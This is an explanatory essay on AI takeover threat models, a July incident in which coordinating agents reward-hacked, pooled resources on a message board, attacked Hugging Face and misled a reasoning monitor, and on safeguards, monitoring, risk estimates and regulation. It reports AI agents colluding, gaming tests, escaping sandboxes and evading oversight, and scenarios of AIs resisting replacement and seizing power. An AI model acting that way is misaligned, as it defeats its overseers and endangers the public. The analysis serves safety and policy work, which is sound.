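Even 300 million AI systems would lose if people could turn off their servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks they would need an "AI headquarters", a place to run computers that people could not or would not shut down. Human allies might rent the servers and buy the property so that it all looked legitimate. The AI systems might also trick a company into thinking its machines were running its own projects, or offer to help a government in return for protection. They could then make money, build factories and develop weapons until attacking them was no longer worthwhile, as is the case with many small countries today.

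The difficulty is the period in between, when the headquarters is large enough to be noticed but still too weak to defend itself. Karnofsky answers that people might see AI systems gathering resources and behaving unethically without realising how serious the threat was. That is possible, but the AI systems would have to deceive many people for a long time, and he calls this part of his argument speculative.

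He also doubts that running fewer AI systems would make people safe. If only a few existed, any AI that broke into enough servers could use much of the world's computing power to run copies of itself.

### From a hidden group to control of a company

Cotra's path to catastrophe starts inside an AI company, where the computing power already is. She told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the July agents had a strong reason to start a rogue deployment but probably lacked the permissions during the days that METR studied. Each had a fixed budget and could not create more agents. She thinks that if one had found an easy way to create more, it would have posted the method on the message board. The new agents could have run without monitoring, with no task except helping the first group cheat. She imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them using too little of the company's computing power for anyone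 to notice.

The group would need to recruit newer models to last. Cotra says that companies train new ones every few weeks, and that the group could send each one instructions for joining. If the group had broken further into the company's systems, it could tamper with the training data so that new models were loyal to it from the start.

Meanwhile, the company would be handing its own work to AI as fast as it could. This is already well under way. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex, its coding agent, produces 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's models generate internally each week. The figure doesn't measure how many decisions Codex makes, but no staff could read everything it writes.

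Cotra thinks this volume of work would hide a rogue group. She points out that if such a group had tampered with the agents that read the July transcripts for METR, the agents' errors would have looked like their usual careless mistakes. In the last stage, governments and armies come to rely on the same models for strategy, drones and robots, and whoever controls the models can take physical power.

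Recruiting new models seems to be the weakest step, because any of them might inform on the group. If each new model had a 20% chance of exposing the group (an invented figure), the group would stay hidden after adding ten models only 11% of the time. None of the July agents is known to have told a person, but in an experiment, two Claude models usually reported a cheating teammate. Tampering with the training data wouldn't require persuading anyone, but it requires much more access and skill than posting a message.

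The path also requires a lasting motive. Agents that only want to pass a test have no obvious reason to keep recruiting after it ends. Cotra suggests that agents that began by helping others cheat might, over time, come to work mainly on keeping the group going. That could happen, since groups that are good at sustaining themselves will outlast the others. But a group would have to survive undetected for some time before this could have much effect.

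### A deal between rival countries' AI systems

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also starts inside a company, but adds a rival country with its own misaligned AI. At the American company, OpenBrain, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. *AI 2027* treats escape as possible but unlikely, because an AI that stays and keeps the company's trust gets to design the next model.

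An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety work, as if Agent-4 had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging that work. OpenBrain's staff become suspicious, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

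Agent-5 soon advises most senior American officials. The leading Chinese AI recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their aims differ, but they agree to support each other's interests against people. Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries put AI in charge of new factories and armies. In 2029 the two governments sign a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor the two AIs designed together. Consensus-1 is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030, once robots can run the economy, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

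The treaty solves the problem of betrayal between AI allies by giving each a successor that already shares its aims, and it has people install that successor themselves. But the AI systems could not have reached the treaty unless Agent-4 had first given Agent-5 the aims it wanted. Agent-4 had to do this in secret, and OpenBrain had just failed to do the same with Agent-4. The scenario makes Agent-4's success believable by giving it 300,000 copies that are better than any human researcher and work at 60 times human speed. A less capable AI would probably have failed at this step.

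The outcome also depends on a human decision. In the alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 used to communicate, and staff question the copies separately. The copies all give the same simple excuse, that the research is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict each other on the details. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

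Real companies are more closely matched than this scenario assumed. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind. With more rivals, a misaligned AI could have more partners, but there would also be more systems that might expose it.

### Many escaped systems and no winner

*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* is another writer's variation on the same story, in which the first danger comes from outside the companies. In mid-2026 a developer releases a capable model for anyone to download. Some people run it carelessly, while others send out copies with money and instructions to multiply. By November 2026 about 100,000 copies are running beyond anyone's control, and by early 2027 about a million.

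About 70% of these systems try to make money, mostly for the people who launched them, and 20% carry out cyberwarfare, usually with a state's resources. Another 7% have miscellaneous goals, some of them kind, and 3% aim to cause destruction. Governments target the most harmful systems first. They start monitoring computing power and make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but the systems evade many of the checks with stolen identities or human help.

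In October 2027, Agent-4 learns that a safer model will replace it and escapes from OpenBrain. The threat finally makes the United States and China cooperate. They build a well-aligned superintelligence together and introduce secure hardware that rogue systems can't use. Agent-4's successor has fewer resources than its opponent, and a conflict could destroy both sides, so it settles for territory in space.

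The rapid early growth is hard to believe, because every copy has to earn, steal or receive enough computing power to run while cloud companies and governments try to shut it down. The scenario's date for the first 100,000 copies has passed, and no population of that size is publicly known. One might still appear later than predicted, since people can already download very capable models.

But even a million escaped systems would not amount to a takeover if most were working for human criminals and rival states rather than uniting against people. In the scenario, several hundred thousand of them do support a common cause, but it is a campaign for AI rights that a few million human activists also support. The real threat to human control comes from Agent-4, a single advanced model. Cotra also thinks the leading companies' newest models are the main danger, because they are more capable and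 have access to far more computing power.

### Whether AI systems could do without people

Data centres depend on people for electricity, repairs and replacement chips. Some sceptics conclude that an AI only slightly smarter than people would have no reason to attack them. They argue that it would be killing the workers who keep it running, and that it would lose any physical fight if people caught it early.

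This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by anything like today's AI systems. But a takeover doesn't require killing anyone. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. AI systems could get people to maintain their machines by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them.

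An AI could also wait. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 but decides against it, because people could probably still shut it down. By the end of 2028, the new factories are producing a million robots a month. Solar panels and hydroelectric plants can run for a while without much attention, but chips eventually fail, and making new ones takes specialised factories and suppliers in many countries.

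Physical dependence therefore gives people time. The amount of time depends on how fast robotics advances and on whether people keep control of factories, power stations and weapons.

### Whether other AI systems would defend people

People would have AI systems on their side too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect them against rogue agents in real time. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

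The defenders initially have the advantage of numbers. If a company runs 5 million agents and 10,000 of them are rogue, the others outnumber them by about 500 to one. The defenders can also work openly, with the company's help.

Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries won't protect people if all their AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them. That is true, but whether all the systems would be like this is in dispute. If only one developer's models are misaligned, other developers' models could be very useful for defending against them. But if all the developers train their models in similar ways, the models may all be misaligned.

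Patel and Cotra disagree about how much independent models would help. Patel hopes that a separately trained model would be more likely to reveal a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the most advanced ones in check, because the open models will be much less capable. The same problem arises in *AI 2027*, where older models monitor Agent-5 but can't understand its work.

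For some kinds of monitoring, however, a weaker model might be enough. For example, it could count the agents running on a company's machines and compare the total with the number that staff have started, without having to interpret the agents' reasoning. This could expose a rogue deployment as long as the rogue agents couldn't change the count.

### Whether warnings would rally people

If AI systems made a few failed attempts first, people might unite to stop them. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that in revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. But the defenders could change just as quickly, including people who had ignored the danger, because almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover.

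Christiano thinks an AI could prevent this by confusing people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said an AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut the AI down, the public might not be able to tell whether the AI was the problem or the government was abusing its power.

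The scenarios make opposite assumptions about whether warning signs lead to lasting action. In the rogue replication story, constant crises maintain the political will to act. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo causes a public outcry, but the company carries on after a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear.

OpenAI's conduct in July fits both. It let the test continue after an alert in June, but shut down the whole family of models within days of learning about the attack on Hugging Face. People seem to respond much better to clear evidence of harm than to warning signs, and a group of agents trying to stay hidden would leave mostly warning signs.

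Even clear evidence may not alarm people if the incident does little damage. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that the July attack did no major harm to Hugging Face or its customers, and that a bank, hospital or government agency with weaker security might have suffered much more.

### Confused agents and messy politics

The July agents ignored each other's requests to wait and undid each other's work, so thousands of them might not be able to carry out a takeover. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by assuming that future technology will link 400,000 copies of Agent-5 through a shared memory, so that they work as a "near-perfect hive mind". Nothing in the July evidence supports that assumption. Cotra makes the more modest point that agents in a rogue deployment could work more efficiently because they wouldn't have to deal with budgets or look for volunteers to sacrifice.

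Confusion among agents would probably harm a secret plan more than it would harm an open attack. The attack on Hugging Face succeeded even though many agents wasted their time, but one careless agent can reveal a hidden group. Cotra says that the agents that took over a research cluster on 19 July were so "loud" that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut them down.

She suspects these agents could have been quieter. She thinks that if the earlier ones had read that people, as well as an automated scorer, would check their work, they might have monitored the staff's Slack messages and slowed down whenever someone became suspicious. Researchers could test this by giving similar agents different information about who checks their work.

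Critics of Karnofsky's argument say it leaves out the rivalry between states, which would shape how anyone used millions of AI workers. Governments might seize the computers, steal the models or attack each other's data centres long before AI systems outnumbered people. A manager also can't usefully direct a million new staff overnight, and new products still need trials, approval and customers.

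These objections make any particular scenario unlikely to come true in detail, but they don't clearly reduce the overall risk. Rivalry with China persuades OpenBrain's committee to keep using an AI it has reason to suspect. If states built secret research sites to survive an enemy attack, those sites would also make good headquarters for an AI.

### How likely people think it is

Researchers have estimated these risks, but often in answer to different questions. Several estimates come from Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026 and speaks about the risk as a private citizen. Fortune (2023) reported an early one. He gave others in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), in a lecture that Wells describes in *Driverless* (2026), and on a podcast that Constantin covers in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next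 year at about 10%* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt's estimate comes from a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026). The estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

| Who and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, August 2026 | How far did the July incident go from the reward hacks of six months earlier towards a full takeover? | It "feels like" more than 50% of the way |
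| Cotra, 2026 | Will agents be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment within six months? | "Quite likely", unless security improves dramatically |
| Christiano, 2023 | Will there be a catastrophe soon after AI reaches human level? | Up to about 50-50 |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Will there be a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control? | 4% within a year, 15% within three |
| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | Will AI take over within three years if development continues as fast as possible? | "Something like a coin flip" |
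| Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Will AI take over within a year? | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Will there be some form of AI takeover by 2040? | About 35–40% |
| Hinton | Will AI cause catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years? | 20% |

Neither of Cotra's statements gives a probability of takeover. The first compares the agents' behaviour with earlier cases on features such as their numbers, ambition and deceptiveness. Going half the distance doesn't make a takeover 50% likely, because the remaining steps may be much harder. The second is about what agents will be able to do by about the end of February 2027. They might have the ability and not use it, or use it and get caught.

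Christiano's 15% estimate from September isn't comparable to the even odds he gave in November, because the 15% takes everything into account, including the chance that people slow AI down, while the November estimate assumes that they don't. His one-year estimates are easier to compare, and they rose from 4% to about 10% in roughly two months. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If nearly all of his 10% depends on superintelligence arriving, his estimates imply about a 30% chance of a takeover if it does.

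Greenblatt's figure is higher partly because it covers about 14 years. Spread evenly, it comes to between 3% and 4% a year, close to Christiano's September estimate. Greenblatt probably expects the risk to be concentrated in the years when AI is improving fastest, though. In a Redwood Research podcast, he said his probability of doom depends on how one defines the question.

Survey estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Asked about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the first outcome could happen,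 so its probability can't be higher, and most of the difference probably came from the wording.

Trained forecasters have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong forecasting records gave a median of about 2% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 12% among AI experts. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, and because they cover only deaths, they exclude a takeover in which few people died. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the risk of an AI catastrophe much lower, below that of a devastating asteroid strike.

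People also disagree about AI itself, especially how quickly it will improve and whether developers will fix misalignment in time. None of them has a tested model for turning those beliefs into a probability. Hinton calls such numbers "gut feelings", and Christiano says his are a way of stating roughly how big he thinks the problem is. The estimates also count a takeover by one extremely capable system the same as one by thousands of cooperating agents, so they don't show how much safer people would be if developers could stop agents from working together.

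## What coordination does to safeguards and risk estimates

A developer relies on tests to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for the agents it will run next week. Forecasts of takeover don't help with that decision. Tests such as ExploitGym score one agent at a time. If agents can work together, the developer also needs to know what a group of them can do and whether several safeguards could fail at once.

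### Testing the group

Limiting each agent's budget and running time doesn't limit a group of cooperating agents in the same way. OpenAI found that the message board let agents pool work and computing power from separate runs. An agent with a small budget could hand its research to one with a large budget, and an experiment's results could reach the board after the agent that arranged it had stopped running. METR describes two agents that agreed to look after each other's modified files, apparently so that the work would survive if either crashed. After 13 July, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the digital signatures that earlier agents had introduced.

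Suppose three safeguards stand between an agent and the internet, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting past all three. If a thousand agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million.

If the thousand agents share what they find, no single agent has to find a way past all three safeguards. The chance that at least one agent finds a way past a particular safeguard is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the chance that the group finds a way past all three is 0.63³, or about 25%.

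This assumes that a method one agent discovers will work for the others, and that agents can study each safeguard without first getting past the one before it. Real groups also waste a lot of effort, as the July agents did. But one in four is so much higher than one in a million that coordination could still raise the risk greatly even if much of the effort were wasted. OpenAI similarly says that in computer security, agents can combine software flaws, passwords and permissions into a route that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately.

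Other researchers make the general case for assessing whole systems. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, argue that interaction can produce behaviour that nobody could deduce from the individual agents. They support this mainly with scenarios, such as an electricity grid on which AI trading agents learn to keep prices high. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, go further and argue that even if each agent appears aligned, a group can drift into collusion as its members interact. They cite market experiments in which each agent pursues its assigned goal and the group ends up dividing the market.

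The July incident only partly supports this, because many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat before they met. Testing a single agent on an impossible task might have revealed that habit, but it would not have shown that over 90% of the established agents would join the attack once a few agents had found a way into Hugging Face.

Small groups don't reliably predict how large ones behave either. In Tan and colleagues' wiki quiz, results from pairs of agents predicted collusion well in groups of up to 16 but often underestimated it in the largest groups. A developer that plans to run thousands of agents on a shared network can't safely extrapolate from a test with ten agents.

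A large test can itself be dangerous, though, since the July incident began as one. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, recommend starting in simulated environments, moving to limited, low-stakes trials, and expanding only if the agents have resisted collusion at each stage. That seems sensible, although models that recognise a simulation may behave differently in it.

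### What a clean record is worth

Shared flaws also make it harder to learn from experience. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% chance of seriously misbehaving on a given day. If the agents fail independently, about ten misbehave every day, and the developer soon notices the problem.

Now suppose that each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 agents misbehave, and that otherwise none do. The average is still ten a day, but the developer has an even chance of going almost two years without seeing a case. When the agents do misbehave, there are no well-behaved ones left to report it.

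Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Even in July, some copies of the same model refused to take part. But the more alike the agents are, the less we can infer from a long quiet period about how bad the worst day could be.

### Safeguards that fail together

No safeguard for AI is fully reliable, so developers use several and hope that one will work when another fails, which engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection this provides depends greatly on whether the failures are independent. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance of total failure is still 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

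The nuclear industry has worked on this problem since the 1970s. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe what is perhaps the most common method, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the failures of a component into those that happen independently and those with a cause that disables every component at once. The second kind makes up a share β of the total. If there are k safeguards and each fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is approximately:

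P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ

The first term is the chance of a failure with a common cause, and the second is the chance that all the safeguards fail independently.

Three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time will all fail together 0.0125% of the time (0.05³) if their failures are independent (β = 0). If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three (β = 0.1), that shared cause makes them fail together 0.5% of the time (0.1 × 0.05), and independent failures coincide another 0.009% or so (0.045³). The total is about 0.51%, roughly 40 times as high, although each safeguard still fails 5% of the time.

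| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three safeguards all fail | Four safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0125% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Adding a fourth safeguard makes total failure much less likely if the safeguards fail independently, but barely changes the risk if a tenth of failures share a cause (β = 10%). In that case, the developer gains far more by reducing β. Cutting it from 10% to 1% makes total failure about eight times less likely with no additional safeguard.

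For industrial safety equipment, a checklist in an international standard gives values of β between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component and the precautions taken. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the checklist's scores look somewhat arbitrary. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, so any value they choose will be closer to a guess. The formula also assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard, when it might disable only two out of three. The formula is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often a design will fail.

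### Where the common causes come from

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to the same root cause. The components might, for example, use the same software or have the same staff, procedures or location.

In July, several of OpenAI's safeguards could fail together. The package store connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate and also had internet access, so control of it weakened both the isolation between sandboxes and their isolation from the internet. Most of OpenAI's safeguards were also missing at the same time because this was a research test, though a list of them would have looked long.

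Commercial pressure could be another common cause. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven ways such techniques could fail, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failures. One is that a developer is unwilling to accept the drawbacks of safety, such as a less capable product. Another is that an AI system's abilities suddenly jump beyond the level at which the techniques work. The comparison covers methods of training and designing AI systems but not monitoring, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would fail along with the training.

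The beta-factor model was made for valves and sensors, which can't search for each other's weaknesses. A group of agents can try to defeat every layer of protection at once, and if it does, the group is the common cause of any failures that result. If one layer is an AI monitor with the same flaw as the agents, it may even help them.

After the incident, OpenAI concluded that its controls must be independent, so that agents would have to get past all of them at the same time. But several of its new measures rely on AI models, including a plan to have its own models search for weaknesses in its defences. Those models could overlook the same things as the models they are meant to protect against. Firewalls and access limits also have flaws, but they don't share a model's training.

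### Using a different model as a check

One way to reduce β is to monitor a model with one from a different family. Two copies of a model are likely to have the same blind spots, so a different model may notice what a copy would miss.

The gain may be smaller than it looks, because developers train their models on similar data in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models and finds that they often make the same mistakes. On one collection of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. The errors of more accurate models were also more similar. If that continues, models will become less useful for catching each other's mistakes as they improve.

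*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident about it. There were only about a dozen such answers, so the overlap could be chance, but agreement between two companies' models does not prove that they are right.

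These studies measure shared mistakes rather than a shared willingness to collude, on which models seem to differ more. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, two Claude models usually reported a cheating teammate, while the other five models rarely did. In the wiki quiz, copies of Gemma often chose the same page title as each other, as did copies of Qwen, but a copy of Gemma and a copy of Qwen rarely did. Using different models may therefore protect better against collusion that depends on thinking alike than against shared mistakes. It doesn't guarantee protection, since GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

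If a developer wants a monitor that isn't based on its own model, the best model available may be a weaker one. Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different cases. Suppose a first monitor misses 5% of attacks. A second, equally good monitor based on the same model shares half of its failures and otherwise fails independently, so both miss about 2.6% of attacks. If the second monitor is instead a weaker one that misses 20% of attacks, but independently of the first, both miss only 1% (0.05 × 0.2). The weaker monitor is then the better choice, unless the agents become so capable that it can no longer follow what they are doing.

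The two monitors also need different evidence. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that everything around it was simulated, which misled a monitor that read its reasoning. A second monitor might also have been misled if it had read the same excuse, even if it ran on a different model.

### Sixty-eight days

The first agent left its note in OpenAI's package store on 12 May. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, 68 days later. Agents had been writing files to the store since at least 20 April, though OpenAI doesn't describe the earliest ones as messages.

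OpenAI could have acted much sooner on information it had. A team saw the board about two weeks after the first note. Staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June and treated the break-in they found on 5 July as a security flaw to repair.

So most of the delay came after people had seen the first signs. More monitors would have helped only if someone had understood what the alerts meant and had the authority to stop the work. In the formula, the people who responded were a common cause, because every alert depended on their judgement.

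Several of OpenAI's changes address this. It is writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem and who can stop a run, and its list of warning signs includes unauthorised coordination between agents. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

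The two limits add up to about an hour. That would have been soon enough with the July agents, which took about four hours to find a cheat that worked for every task, and nearly 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several places.

The rule also shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue a test. On 27 June, staff knew that the alert was genuine but saw no need to stop the test. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it if they had classed the alert as one of the most serious. Staff will be tempted to class fewer alerts that way. If a company ran 20,000 agents a day and its monitor raised a serious false alarm for one in a thousand, staff would have 20 false alarms a day to clear, each of which could stop someone's research.

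### What else OpenAI changed

OpenAI has also tried to make a group less likely to form. Its new sandboxes for risky work have two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster, so that a single failure should not open a route to the internet. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. These changes remove couplings, in line with the formula.

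Monitoring of written reasoning is now required whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in OpenAI's training or testing. For the more capable Astra models, the requirement also covers all other tool use. The requirement closes the gap that left the July test unmonitored.

Other changes target the agents' incentives. OpenAI is making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. An agent can now earn a reward for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The July agents all faced impossible tasks, so an acceptable way to give up could remove much of their reason to cooperate with each other. But an agent might learn to give up too early, and a grader can't always tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

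OpenAI is also building training exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original permissions when they meet "persuasive peers". The aim is to stop one agent's GO from overriding another's doubts. But OpenAI also wants its agents to follow reasonable requests from teammates, so they have to learn who counts as a teammate. OpenAI announced the training in August without giving results on how well it works in a large group.

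These measures slowed OpenAI down. It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its production setup had already cut break-ins more than a hundredfold in tests of individual agents, but a developer can't assume the same reduction for a group of agents without testing one.

### What carries over from cartels

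Governments have spent more than a century trying to stop companies from colluding. Idowu and colleagues sort the governments' methods into five groups and ask how each might work for AI agents, though some transfer much better than others.

Leniency for members who confess is the most famous safeguard against cartels. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Leniency works because each member fears that another will confess first. It may not work on copies of one model, since they are likely to all confess or all stay silent.

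Idowu and colleagues add that agents may lack anything like awareness that they are colluding, in which case they would have nothing to confess. Others might file false reports, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward. An agent would also have to believe the offer, which is a problem for any deal with an AI system. The need for a safe and obvious place to report still applies. Some of the July agents considered alerting a person but saw no way to do it. A developer that cuts an agent's channels to prevent collusion should leave one open for reporting.

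Sanctions transfer less well. In a simulation by Idowu and colleagues, pricing programs learned to collude, but the collusion almost disappeared when the researchers imposed a large enough penalty on any program whose price rose above the market average. Prices are easy to see, though, and where the forbidden behaviour is hidden, a penalty may teach agents to avoid detection instead. A company also remains the same company after a fine, whereas a developer can retrain or replace a model at any time, and an agent that is about to stop running has little to lose. Pierucci and colleagues still favour rewards and penalties, enforced by a system of rules while the agents are at work, but they propose this framework without testing it.

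Audits may work better on AI agents than on people. A developer can record every message and action, and can run the same situation again with one thing changed, as Anthropic did with its models' break-ins. Investigators can't do that with a cartel's meetings. Idowu and colleagues suggest repeating an episode with communication reduced or cut off. If the agents still behave alike, a shared flaw is a more likely explanation than messages, and the developer knows which problem to fix. Audits at random times also make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect a check. These audits depend on records that the agents can't alter and reviewers who can cope with the volume. In July METR had to leave most of the reading to a model that had taken part.

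Regulators can also change the rules of a market to make collusion harder. Sealed bids prevent companies from signalling to each other during an auction. The European Commission got container shipping lines to stop publicly announcing future price rises. For AI agents, the equivalent is to limit messages to what a task requires and to change which agents work together. This can work, but it also makes legitimate teamwork harder.

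Bringing in newcomers is less promising, because new agents will disrupt a group only if they have some reason to act against it. Three French mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered the market in 2012 and forced them to compete. Idowu and colleagues propose disrupting groups of agents in the same way, by adding new and different ones, and cite research in which this kind of variety reduced collusion between language models. But the fourth operator gained customers by undercutting the others, whereas a newcomer to the July message board gained more by joining in, because the agents there weren't competing.

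Separating the people who run a system from those who oversee it is the simplest method to transfer, because it applies to the developer's staff. Idowu and colleagues say that a team that trains agents to perform well should not decide what counts as collusion or when to act on it. They also recommend outside audits. An internal safety group and a committee of OpenAI's foundation board reviewed the company's response to the incident, and OpenAI invited METR in. But OpenAI chose the dates METR could cover, and the questions the two agreed on did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective.

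## What governments and the industry could do

OpenAI introduced its new safeguards voluntarily, and it could weaken them if a competitor pulled ahead. Governments can make safeguards compulsory, prepare for their failure, or slow AI development so that safety research has more time. To do any of this well, they need to know what is happening inside the companies.

### Reporting incidents

A company whose agents attack someone has a reason to keep quiet. Google disclosed its three cases from May only when a newspaper asked about them. A reporting law takes the decision about whether to disclose away from the company. It also helps a government notice when several companies share a problem, as they did with Irregular's faulty tests.

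Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as such an incident, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out, but only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report about the July incident, because nobody was hurt and the agents were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

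The European Union's rules are broader. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. They also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

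The European Commission is now testing how far these rules reach. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

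The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. OpenAI can claim the exemption more easily for its internal research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

Reporting laws can also punish the companies that look hardest for problems. Anthropic found its fourth case only because it searched again, and a company that never looked would have had nothing to disclose. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, and the US regulator usually waives penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could collect warnings like the ones OpenAI's staff saw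 in May and June, which a law that only covers actual harm would have missed.

### Letting outsiders in

METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI invited it. On 29 September, six companies promised President Trump something more regular. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord calls for four layers of protection:

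- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training as well as after release. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

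The companies have since agreed to hire auditors and form internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold their first board reviews by then.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump calls it morally binding. The vice president has praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Supporters of this approach worry that rules would slow American companies. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", in a post quoted by CGTN (2026).

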